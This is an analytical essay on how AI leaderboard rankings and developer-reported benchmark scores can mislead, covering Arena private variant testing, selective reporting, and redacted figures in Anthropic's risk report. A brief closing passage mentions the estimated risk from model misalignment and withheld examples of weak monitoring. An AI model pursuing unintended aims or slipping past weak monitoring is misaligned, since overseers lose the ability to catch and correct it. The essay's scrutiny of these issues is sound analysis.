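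Arena relies on this distinction to defend private testing. Its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that helping developers choose their best model "is part of a benchmark's job", and that the luck disappears as new votes arrive. In a statement reported by The Decoder, Arena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit people's preferences. Users benefit if the developer then releases a better model. But the 35 points measure what Arena's voters like, which may not be what a hospital or a software company needs. A developer that can test only one variant also cannot look for a similar gain.

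### Meta's 27 private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million battles involving 243 public models from 42 providers. Arena's published data leaves out private tests, so the researchers looked for them on the site. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 battles in which they asked both models who they were. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so these battles should not have affected the ratings.

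They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Meta's variants appeared shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding, for a total of 43. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs.

The counts are approximate because they rely on the models' answers about who made them, which are sometimes wrong. Another 14 variants never gave a usable answer. The period also covered a major Meta launch, so companies that released models at other times may have tested more variants than were counted. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* on the NeurIPS conference website no longer names Meta and instead refers to one provider that tested 27 variants before publishing a model in second place.

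Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. In its 2025 reply, Arena said its rules had been public since March 2024 and any provider could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for. It said larger labs tested more because they develop more models. It also said it had helped the AI company Cohere, where many of the paper's authors work, test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

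The two accounts are partly compatible, because a rule can be open to everyone and still mainly benefit those who know about it. Singh and colleagues say they learned that some companies were testing several variants only after they contacted Arena in November 2024, and that Cohere had launched no private tests before their study. Arena promised in its reply to "explicitly state" in a future policy that all providers could test multiple variants, and the current policy does so. The promise suggests that the earlier wording was unclear.

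Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and the study began after its staff noticed that one of their models appeared less often than proprietary ones. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service has since reached $100 million in annualized revenue. Some of the service's customers are probably companies that Arena ranks.

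### Identical models with different scores

Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of Meta's unpublished variants, so they ran their own test. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between.

Arena, which gave the lower score as 1054, replied correctly that the scores are not evidence of a real difference because their confidence intervals overlap. The intervals extend about 21 points either side, which implies a standard error of about 11 points for each copy. With errors of that size, the scores of two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time.

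A gap of this size between two copies is ordinary, but it also supports the researchers' argument. A developer choosing between the copies would publish the 1069, and anyone who submits a model twice could get a similar gain. On average, the better of two copies would score six points too high.

The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. These intervals also overlap, but if the versions were equally good, a 38-point gap would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. At least part of the gap is probably real, and that part would remain with new votes.

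Arena's argument about overlapping intervals helps readers only if the ranking reflects the overlap. Arena wrote in its changelog in July 2025 that models with overlapping intervals would tie, but Hays and colleagues reported in March 2026 that Arena did not allow ties. Without ties, the copy that scores higher by chance ranks higher, and readers have to check the intervals to see how little that rank means.

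### How large the gain could be

The second version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two different results for what appears to be the same simulation. According to a summary box, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but according to the main text, testing 20 raises it by about 50. They can't both be right, since testing more variants should raise the best score further.

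Under the formula above, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires their measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With the same spread, ten variants would gain about 41 points. For ten variants to gain 100 points, the standard deviation would have to be about 65.

The larger figure is probably left over from the first version. Arena objected that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrarily chosen spread, and that this choice determined the result. According to the second version, the researchers simulated battles and calculated ratings from them, which is presumably where the main text's 50 points comes from.

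Luck alone is unlikely to produce even 50 points. If the 20 variants were equally good, a result that large would require each to have only about 170 votes, far below Arena's minimum. The simulation must therefore include real differences between variants, very small samples, or both.

Arena's simulation used identical variants and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple formula gives 14, so Arena's figure is a plausible estimate of the effect of luck alone. But its technical note assumes at least 3,000 votes per model, and the current policy lets a model onto the leaderboard with 1,000. With 1,000 votes, the gain from 50 variants would be about 25 points. Arena calls the effect minimal, which is fair for a user choosing between two models, but 11 points could still move a model up three or four places near the top.

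### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case involved a different problem, a mismatch between the ranked model and the released one. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, but the model that had earned its high place on Arena was a separate "experimental" version that Meta had customized to appeal to human voters.

In a statement reprinted by the software developer Willison (2025), Arena said "Meta should have made it clearer" that the model was customized. It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and said it would add the public version to the leaderboard and tighten its policies.

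More votes would not have solved this problem, because they would only have made the experimental version's rating more precise. Most people couldn't use that version, so even an accurate score could have misled anyone who downloaded Maverick because of it.

Under Arena's current rules, a developer that wants a public score before the full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must make that model public within two weeks. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released model differs from the tested one. Developers must also keep a listed model available for at least 30 days. The rules don't require a developer to disclose how many other models it tested first.

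### From 2,000 fresh votes to "enough"

In its 2025 reply, Arena said it would account for the luck that comes from private testing. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 more votes after release.

The rule that Arena introduced in September 2025 is broader than the original plan but less precise. The label, now "preliminary", applies to any model that a developer tested anonymously and then released, even if the developer tested only one. Under the original plan, a developer could have tested exactly ten variants without receiving a label. With 2,000 votes each, the best of ten equally good variants would score about 12 points too high.

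However, neither the policy nor the changelog specifies how many fresh votes are enough. The policy also doesn't specify whether Arena drops the private votes once the fresh ones arrive. If Arena keeps them, the winner's score in a 27-variant test with 1,000 private votes per variant would still be 11 points too high after 1,000 fresh votes, which could matter. After 9,000 fresh votes, the error would shrink to about two points, which hardly matters.

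Arena can exclude old votes. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, but gave no reason in the changelog. Doing the same for every privately tested model would remove the gain from luck but widen the intervals in the first weeks.

Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena go further by publishing every variant's score, with no option to withdraw it, and limiting each provider to about three private variants at a time. Arena still lists only publicly available models. Publishing every score would discourage some useful early testing, since few companies want a public record of their failed experiments. Publishing only the number of variants would be less intrusive and would still let readers estimate how much to allow for luck.

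### Unequal sampling and retired models

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies' models appeared in far more battles than others. In their sample, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the start-up Reka took part in more than 3.3%.

This comparison probably exaggerates the usual difference. It uses each company's highest daily rate, which tends to be higher for companies with more models, and the researchers collected only about 150 battles a day. The totals are more reliable. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

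Arena objected that the paper had undercounted open models, and put their share at 40.9% rather than 8.8%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. The paper's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Extra votes make a model's rating more precise but don't raise it. The developer benefits because it sees more of the prompts that visitors write and can train its next model on them.

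To estimate how much Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a Llama model. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the leaderboard. That objection is fair, but the experiment still suggests that Arena's prompts are distinctive enough to be worth training on.

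The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. They call the 205 "silently deprecated", but at least nine must have been on the official list, because the two groups add up to 252. Most of the 205 were not listed. Retirement affected 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models.

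Retiring a model can change the remaining models' ratings, just as adding or dropping groups changes an average. In one of the paper's simulations, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. If Arena retires D before the second kind becomes common, B's rating includes its early wins over D but not the losses that would have followed. In the simulation, this ranked B too high and D too low.

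The simulation used only four models and a sharp change in tasks, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how large it is on Arena. But visitors' prompts have changed considerably. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and a retired model that is good at Russian would have had little chance to benefit from that increase.

Arena now keeps a public list of every model it retires from battles. It can retire a model because the developer has released a newer version, others offer something cheaper and better, or the model is no longer available. The list doesn't update the old ratings.

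### Selection without secrecy

A developer can also benefit from luck by openly submitting several near-identical models. Hays and colleagues simulated this by treating Arena's published ratings on 1 January 2026 as the truth and adding copies of existing models. Adding a single copy improved some models' best rank by seven places or more. The gains were larger on specialized leaderboards, such as the one for coding, where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer. Publishing every score would let readers spot the duplicates but would not stop the luckiest copy from ranking too high.

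The proposed solution requires each developer to rank its own models in advance. No model may then score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose Cohere had ranked its two identical copies before the vote. Both scores would stand if it had ranked the copy that scored 1069 first; otherwise, the 1069 would be lowered to 1052. Cohere couldn't know which copy would score higher by chance, so on average it would gain nothing from submitting the second one.

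If the model a company ranks highest scores low by chance, the method also lowers the scores of the models ranked below it, including a small open-weight one that might otherwise have led its own category. This gives the company a reason to misreport its ranking. Hays and colleagues suggest enforcing the developer's ranking only between models whose confidence intervals overlap, so that the ranking stops affecting scores once there are enough votes.

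Leaderboards based on fixed tests have the same problem even if nobody hides anything, because the top score among many noisy ones is usually too high. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this error for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. They repeatedly drew smaller random sets from the tasks, found the winner on each, and compared its score there with its score on the full test. After scaling the difference to the size of the full test, they estimated that the 79.2% shared by the two leaders was 0.9 percentage points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Their correction covers only the 173 listed models, so hidden variants could add to the error.

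If hidden variants resemble each other, they matter less on a fixed test than on Arena. Similar models tend to fail the same questions on a fixed test, so their scores rise and fall together. On Arena, even identical copies collect separate votes, so their scores can still differ. Yang and Chen (2026) calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related variants require the same safety margin as five to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are.

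They then calculated how many hidden variants a provider could have tested before its published lead stopped being convincing. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines six fixed tests, 391 of 394 leads over the next-ranked model from another provider were too small to be convincing even if nobody had tested any hidden variants. The top model's lead was larger and would remain convincing with up to 17 hidden variants, but not with 27, if the variants' scores had a correlation of at least 0.56. A stricter calculation, which also allows for errors in the other estimates, lowers the limit to eight.

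Nobody outside the company knows how many variants it tested. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers for this number and for a record showing that they fixed their list of variants before seeing any results. They add that the number alone would not prove that a developer had done this.

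## Benchmark scores that developers leave out

Arena decides how to test the models on its leaderboard, but a developer announcing a model decides which benchmarks to report, which tasks to count, how much computation the model may use on each question, and which rival scores to print beside its own. The developer can leave something out at each step, with or without meaning to mislead.

### Tasks left out of a benchmark

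OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* explains that OpenAI left out 23 of the tasks because their solutions could not run on its infrastructure. A footnote lists the omitted tasks and gives the score as 52.1% if they are counted as failures. If GPT-4.1 had solved all 23, the score would have been 56.7%.

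OpenAI's stated reason is unrelated to the model's performance, so this omission is closer to a minimum-sample rule than to selective disclosure. Leaving tasks out can still change a ranking. A rival that solved 53% of all 500 tasks would appear to trail GPT-4.1, although it might have solved more tasks. The possible error also grows with the score. For a model that solved 95% of the 477 remaining tasks, counting the missing ones as failures would lower its score by 4.4 points.

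Leaving out tasks was fairly common, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI again used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Epoch itself leaves out 16. Anthropic later fixed the problems and ran all 500, which suggests that other developers could have too, with enough effort. Until then, scores under the same benchmark name could cover 477, 484, 489 or 500 tasks.

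### A whole benchmark dropped

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the o3 model had not consistently solved and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models from three companies could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory, so their scores partly reflected what they had seen in training.

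Later outside tests suggest that OpenAI had little to hide when it dropped *SWE-bench Verified*, although dropping a benchmark can conceal a weak result. By September 2026, Vals AI listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% on the benchmark, less than a point behind the leader, Claude Opus 5, at 97.0%. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on it too, because scores are so close to the maximum.

Those scores also bear on OpenAI's reasons for dropping the benchmark. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84%. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 unless someone had repaired them. Either the models had learned the expected solutions in training, as OpenAI suspects, or many of the faulty tests were easier to pass than its reviewers thought. If the models had learned the solutions,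 that is a good reason to drop the benchmark. Easier tests would weaken OpenAI's case, although a benchmark on which several models score above 96% is of little use for comparing them anyway.

### o3 and FrontierMath

A score can also mislead when readers don't know the test conditions. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. The next-best model had solved 2%. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* presents the gap as a reason to scrutinize AI benchmarks closely.

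Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two scores. If both tests had used 200 problems, the 95% intervals would run from about 7% to 15% for the lower score and from 20% to 31% for the higher one. At least three things differed between the tests. OpenAI's chief research officer said at the announcement that the 25% came from letting the model use unusually large amounts of computing. Epoch used an updated set of problems. The model had also changed. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI explained that the company had optimized the released version for cost and general usefulness.

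Independent evidence supports Zhou's explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different set of reasoning tests, also found that the released o3 did significantly worse than the December preview. OpenAI's original figure may therefore have been accurate, but customers could not use the version that earned it, as with Llama 4 Maverick on Arena. OpenAI disclosed the heavy use of computing only in general terms, and a reader who saw just the headline figure would not have known about it.

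Suspicion also grew because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, which OpenAI and the benchmark's developer kept quiet until the o3 announcement. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) says they had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. It calls the affair a scandal, but also says that widespread intentional misconduct is hard or impossible to prove. The released model's lower score doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, since the other differences could account for it.

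Epoch AI admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. It also describes a planned set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. This set would be a useful but rough check. A model that solved 12 of the 50 would have a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 37%, so only a large unfair advantage would stand out.

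### Grok 3 and a rival's missing score

xAI announced its model Grok 3 in February 2025. A chart in the announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), compared Grok 3 with other models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school pupils. xAI's highest scores came from a method called cons@64, in which the model tries each problem 64 times and only its most common answer counts.

Grading a model on its most common answer across 64 tries can raise its score a great deal. Suppose a model gets a problem right on 40% of its tries and never gives the same wrong answer on more than 10% of them. It will fail 60% of the time when given a single try, but its most common answer across 64 tries will almost certainly be right.

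| AIME 2025 | Most common of 64 answers | Single try |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 93.3% | 77.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 90.8% | 82% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini-high | not in the chart | 86.6% |

The figures are from Data Phoenix, which reports that an OpenAI employee objected to the comparison. Both Grok models score higher than o3-mini-high if readers compare their 64-try scores with its single-try score, but lower if all three are compared on single tries. Even the lead in the first comparison is small, because the gap between 93.3% and 86.6% is one problem on a 15-problem AIME paper.

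xAI's Babushkin replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts of its own. Tech Edition (2025) points out that OpenAI's charts had mainly compared its own models with each other. Babushkin's reply may be a fair complaint about the industry, but it gives no reason for leaving out the rival's 64-try score. An independent researcher later drew up a chart that gave nearly every model's score under the same method.

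xAI seems to have handled this better in 2026. Onyx Digital Intelligence (2026), in *The table was honest*, a personal blog, examined the launch table for Grok 4.6, which covers ten benchmarks and four models. A footnote says that xAI used the best published score for each rival, and competitors have the top result in seven of the ten rows. The blogger had expected to find cherry-picking. xAI still chose the ten benchmarks, so the table can't show how Grok 4.6 compares on the others.

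A developer can also mix results from different versions of its own model. According to Branford and Kraft, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in a January 2026 interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If one version scored 80% on coding and 60% on mathematics, and another scored the reverse, Meta could have reported 80% for both, even though neither version achieved both scores. This is also best-of-N selection, but the developer picks the best version separately for each benchmark.

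### How much of the record is missing

These disputes attracted attention because someone had another score to compare with the developer's, but usually nobody has one. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from developers, leaderboards and outside testers. Of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark with at least one result, 98.2% had results from only one party.

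The 98.2% figure mainly shows how rarely anyone else checks a published score, whoever produced it. The only party reporting a result is often an outside tester. The share of results that came only from the developer was 15.1% for benchmarks of AI agents, 12.5% for general benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

Details of the tests were even scarcer. Reuel and colleagues found that at least one of the basic settings another tester would need to repeat the result was missing in 96.5% of cases. The limit on answer length was missing in 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, in 93.9%. For tests of AI agents, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run were always missing. Where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same pair, the outsider gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developer gave none.

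Some of these details may be in documents that the project's software did not capture, so developers may disclose slightly more than the figures show. Still, without the settings, a reader who finds two different scores for one model can't tell whether one tester gave the model more computing power or more attempts, as in the o3 and Grok 3 disputes, or made a mistake.

Such differences are common where people have checked for them. In 52% of 181 sets of results that several organisations had reported, the results differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences are due to noise, which the 5% threshold doesn't account for. If a model's true score was 50% and two testers each gave it a different random set of 100 questions, their results would differ by more than five points over 40% of the time.

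Most possible results don't exist. The collection includes 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which make about 3.7 million possible pairs, and it has results for 1.4% of them. Many are missing for legitimate reasons. Nobody needs the score of an obsolete model on a new test, and a text-only model can't take a test about images. Running every model on every benchmark would also cost far too much.

### Why gaps don't prove selection

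A developer could easily exploit this. Suppose its model is exactly as good as a rival's on average over 20 benchmarks, but the gap between them on individual benchmarks has a standard deviation of five points. If the developer runs all 20 and publishes only its best eight results relative to the rival, its model will appear to lead by about 4.6 points. More trials would not remove this lead, because the model really is better on those eight benchmarks. Readers don't see the other twelve, where it is worse on average.

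Another developer might publish eight scores because its customers care about those eight subjects. Its expected lead over the rival would be zero, but its report would also have twelve blanks. Counting the blanks doesn't distinguish the two developers, so readers need some evidence of how the missing scores differ from the published ones.

Researchers sometimes cite a disputed score as evidence that developers leave scores out. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) says that developers publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and leave the others undisclosed. Its example is a Gemini model that Google scored at 71.8% on MMLU, the general knowledge test, and outside researchers scored at 65.2%. The gap is a good reason to want independent testing, but it doesn't show that a score was left out, because both sides published one for the same benchmark.

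### A test for strategic reporting

Ho and colleagues attempted a more direct test with the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. If developers tune their models to certain benchmarks, or report only flattering scores, models should look more capable on the benchmarks that developers report than on those they don't. The researchers used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be about equally difficult. This left nine benchmarks that at least one of eight large AI labs had reported and ten that none had.

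They then estimated each model's capability twice, once from each group of benchmarks. To put the two estimates on the same scale, they added one shared benchmark to both groups, and repeated this with a different shared benchmark each time. On average, the estimates from the benchmarks that labs report were 0.12 units higher. At the rates of progress in the paper, a gain of that size takes two to three months.

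To see whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each shared benchmark and measured the difference between the two halves. Random splits quite often produced a gap as large as the real one, with p-values from 0.1 to 0.37 depending on the shared benchmark and an average of 0.22. The researchers conclude that they have no statistically significant evidence of developers optimizing for benchmarks or reporting scores strategically.

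But with only 19 benchmarks, the test could miss a fairly large effect. If random gaps roughly follow a bell curve, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that the true gap would need to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units for the test to detect it 80% of the time. That is six to eight months of progress at the paper's main rate of 0.55 units a year. The ten best models in the paper were within about 0.2 units of each other, so strategic reporting could have changed their order without being detected by this test.

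The way the researchers sorted the benchmarks makes selective reporting even harder to detect. They counted a benchmark as reported if any lab had published a score on it. Suppose OpenAI reported a benchmark and Google left it out because Google's model did badly. The benchmark would still count as reported for both companies, so Google's omission could not create the gap that the test is designed to detect.

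The statistical model could also hide part of the effect, because it estimates the benchmarks' difficulty from the same scores. If every lab tuned its models to the same benchmark and they all gained equally, the benchmark would appear easier, but the models wouldn't appear more capable. The test is therefore better at detecting gains that only some models make.

So the result is some evidence against very large distortions across the industry, but almost none about whether a particular company hid a particular score. The gap was positive, which slightly supports the suspicion. A fairer test would compare the scores each lab published with scores outsiders later obtained for the same model on benchmarks the lab had skipped.

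### Missing costs in scientific papers

Research papers that use AI for scientific analysis also have missing figures. Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026), in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, collected 2,507 comparisons between methods from 268 papers. They had figures for performance in 87% of the comparisons but for computing cost in only 45%. Authors who favour AI might be leaving out the cost when it is embarrassingly high.

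In the 1,122 comparisons where AI replaced an older method, the researchers tested whether papers gave a cost figure more often when AI outperformed the older method than when it did not. They found no detectable difference (p = 0.81).

But this test compares cost reporting with performance, and the worry is about cost. The same data allow a more direct comparison, because even papers without cost figures had to indicate which method was more expensive. AI was the more expensive method in 55% of the 435 comparisons with a cost figure and, calculating from the paper's totals, in about 71% of the 687 without one. One would expect this pattern if authors were less likely to report costs when they were high.

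Part of the difference comes from which older methods AI was compared with. AI is usually cheaper than a scientific simulation and more expensive than a traditional statistical method, and papers gave cost figures more often when the older method was a simulation. This alone would lower the share of comparisons in which AI was more expensive from 65% of all 1,122 to about 61% of those with figures, but the actual share was 55%. Some papers also contributed many comparisons, so a few papers with unusual habits could account for some of the remaining gap. Manso and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully correct for reporting bias, and their null result offers little reassurance about costs.

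### Why a missing score should count against a developer

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers could not profit from hiding bad news if buyers were sceptical enough. Suppose a developer has run a benchmark and the score is equally likely to be 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The developer can't lie about the score, but it can withhold it.

Readers might first assume that a silent developer scored the average, 50%. A developer with 70% or 90% would then publish, because its score is higher than readers assume. Readers who realize this will expect a silent developer to have 10%, 30% or 50%, which average 30%, so a developer with 50% has a reason to publish too. Readers will then expect 10% or 30%, an average of 20%, so a developer with 30% also publishes. That leaves only a developer with 10%, which gains nothing by staying silent because readers can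 work out its score.

On this argument, no rule would be needed to force developers to publish, because readers could assume the worst about every missing score. But readers can do this only if they know that the score exists.

Suppose the developer runs the benchmark only half the time, and readers can't tell whether it did. Some silent developers now have nothing to hide, and their models would average 50%. A developer that did run the test will publish 50% or more and hide 10% or 30%. Half of all developers have no score and a fifth have a low one, so the average model behind a silence would score

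(0.5 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 30) / 0.7 ≈ 41%

Readers who reason perfectly will assume a missing score is 41%, so a developer whose model scored 30% makes it look 11 points better by leaving the score out. More scepticism would not fix this, because readers who assumed 10% would be badly wrong about the models that nobody had tested. A developer could fix it by listing every benchmark it ran, even without the scores. Readers could then assume the worst when a listed benchmark has no score, without marking the model down on benchmarks the developer didn't run.

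The argument also holds only if publishing a score has no downside. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified on the grounds that its scores had become misleading, and a reader who took the missing score as a sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly would have been wrong.

### Whether readers are sceptical enough

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the argument in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One participant, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to another participant, the receiver, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one.

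A missing benchmark score can mean that nobody ran the test, but the experiment avoided this problem because receivers knew that every sender had a number. If everyone had reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, senders would have shown every number from 2 upwards, and receivers would have guessed 1 when a sender showed nothing.

Senders showed the high numbers but often hid the low ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough and guessed too high when they saw nothing. When the researchers asked senders what they expected receivers to guess, their answers were accurate on average, and those who expected high guesses hid more. Hiding a low number was therefore sensible, given how receivers guessed. If receivers guess 2 when they see nothing, for example, a sender with a 1 is better off hiding it.

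When receivers repeatedly learned the true number after guessing, they became more sceptical of senders who withheld it, and senders had less to gain from doing so.

Readers of AI announcements get very little feedback of this kind. They learn a missing score only if someone else runs the test and publishes the result, and *Evaluation Cards* found that a second party had done so for fewer than one in 50 of the pairs it covered. Their task is also harder than that of the receivers in the experiment, who knew that there was a number to guess.

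## Redactions and threshold-only statements in AI risk reports

In a risk report, a developer judges how much harm its models could cause. Outsiders can run a benchmark that the developer skipped if the model is public, but they can't reproduce much of the evidence in a risk report because it comes from unreleased models, security records and the company's own research. Developers withhold details from the public version in two main ways. They redact specific passages or figures, or they make threshold-only statements, which give a quantity as above or below a limit without giving its value.

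Anthropic used both redactions and threshold-only statements in its August 2026 Risk Report, which it published on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

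### How much "below 2" leaves out

A company could truthfully say that AI speeds up its research by a factor below 2 whether the factor is 1.1 or 1.97. In a year, it would complete what would otherwise take about 13 months at a factor of 1.1, and almost two years at 1.97.

The loss is greater when a company repeats the statement over time. In this invented series, a company publishes a report every six months:

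| Report | Speed-up from AI | Public statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | Below 2 |
| 2 | 1.30 | Below 2 |
| 3 | 1.60 | Below 2 |
| 4 | 1.97 | Below 2 |
| 5 | 2.03 | Above 2 |

Readers see no change while the speed-up grows by 79%, and then an apparently dramatic change when it grows by 3%.

A threshold-only statement also doesn't show how sure the company is. Suppose the estimate has a standard error of 0.3 and its errors follow a bell curve. The chance that the true factor exceeds 2 is about 0.1% if the estimate is 1.1, and 46% if it is 1.97. "Below 2" accurately describes the company's best estimate in both cases, but some readers will take it to mean that the company is confident the true factor is below 2. For 95% confidence, the estimate would have to be about 1.5 or lower.

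Even so, the statement is more useful than a blank. It may be all that readers need if a company's policy requires extra precautions at 2 and the true figure is nowhere near it. The statement helps less when the figure is close to the limit.

### What the private version said

METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read a private version of the report and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

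The private version of the report put Anthropic much closer to a factor of 2 than most readers of the public version would have guessed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the result as about 2.

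The 1.97 comes from a single indicator and isn't Anthropic's overall estimate, so the second decimal place means little. Anthropic's remark about plausibly exceeding 2 matters more. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but it gave readers little reason to suspect that the company was unsure whether the true value was above or below 2.

The warning threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in its models' capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs, caused the increase.

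The policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so a company can meet the first condition before it measures a factor of 2. With an indicator at 1.97 and models still improving, Anthropic could reasonably have expected to reach 2 soon. It later told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra notes. Then, in an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

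### Three baselines for a factor of 2

The meaning of "twice as fast" also depends on the baseline, and these documents use three. In the August report, Anthropic compared its research with the same work done without AI. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a larger study published the same day as METR's review, compares recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

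In that study, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without it would have been 1.2. The speed-up from AI alone is 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. By Anthropic's own August baseline, its speed-up from AI could therefore have been below 2 in October, even though its rate of progress had doubled.

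The policy's baseline could change the answer again. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace before AI helped was 10% above its average from March 2024 to October 2025, METR's factor of 2 would be 1.8 under the policy. Readers would need the underlying rates to convert one measure into another, and "below 2" doesn't provide them.

Cotra concluded from the published parts of METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her conclusion is firmer than that of METR's review, partly because she used evidence up to October, while the review covered July's models.

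### Withheld examples of weak monitoring

In the August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web. These words are less precise than a numerical threshold, so readers can see that the estimate rose but not whether it rose by half or tenfold.

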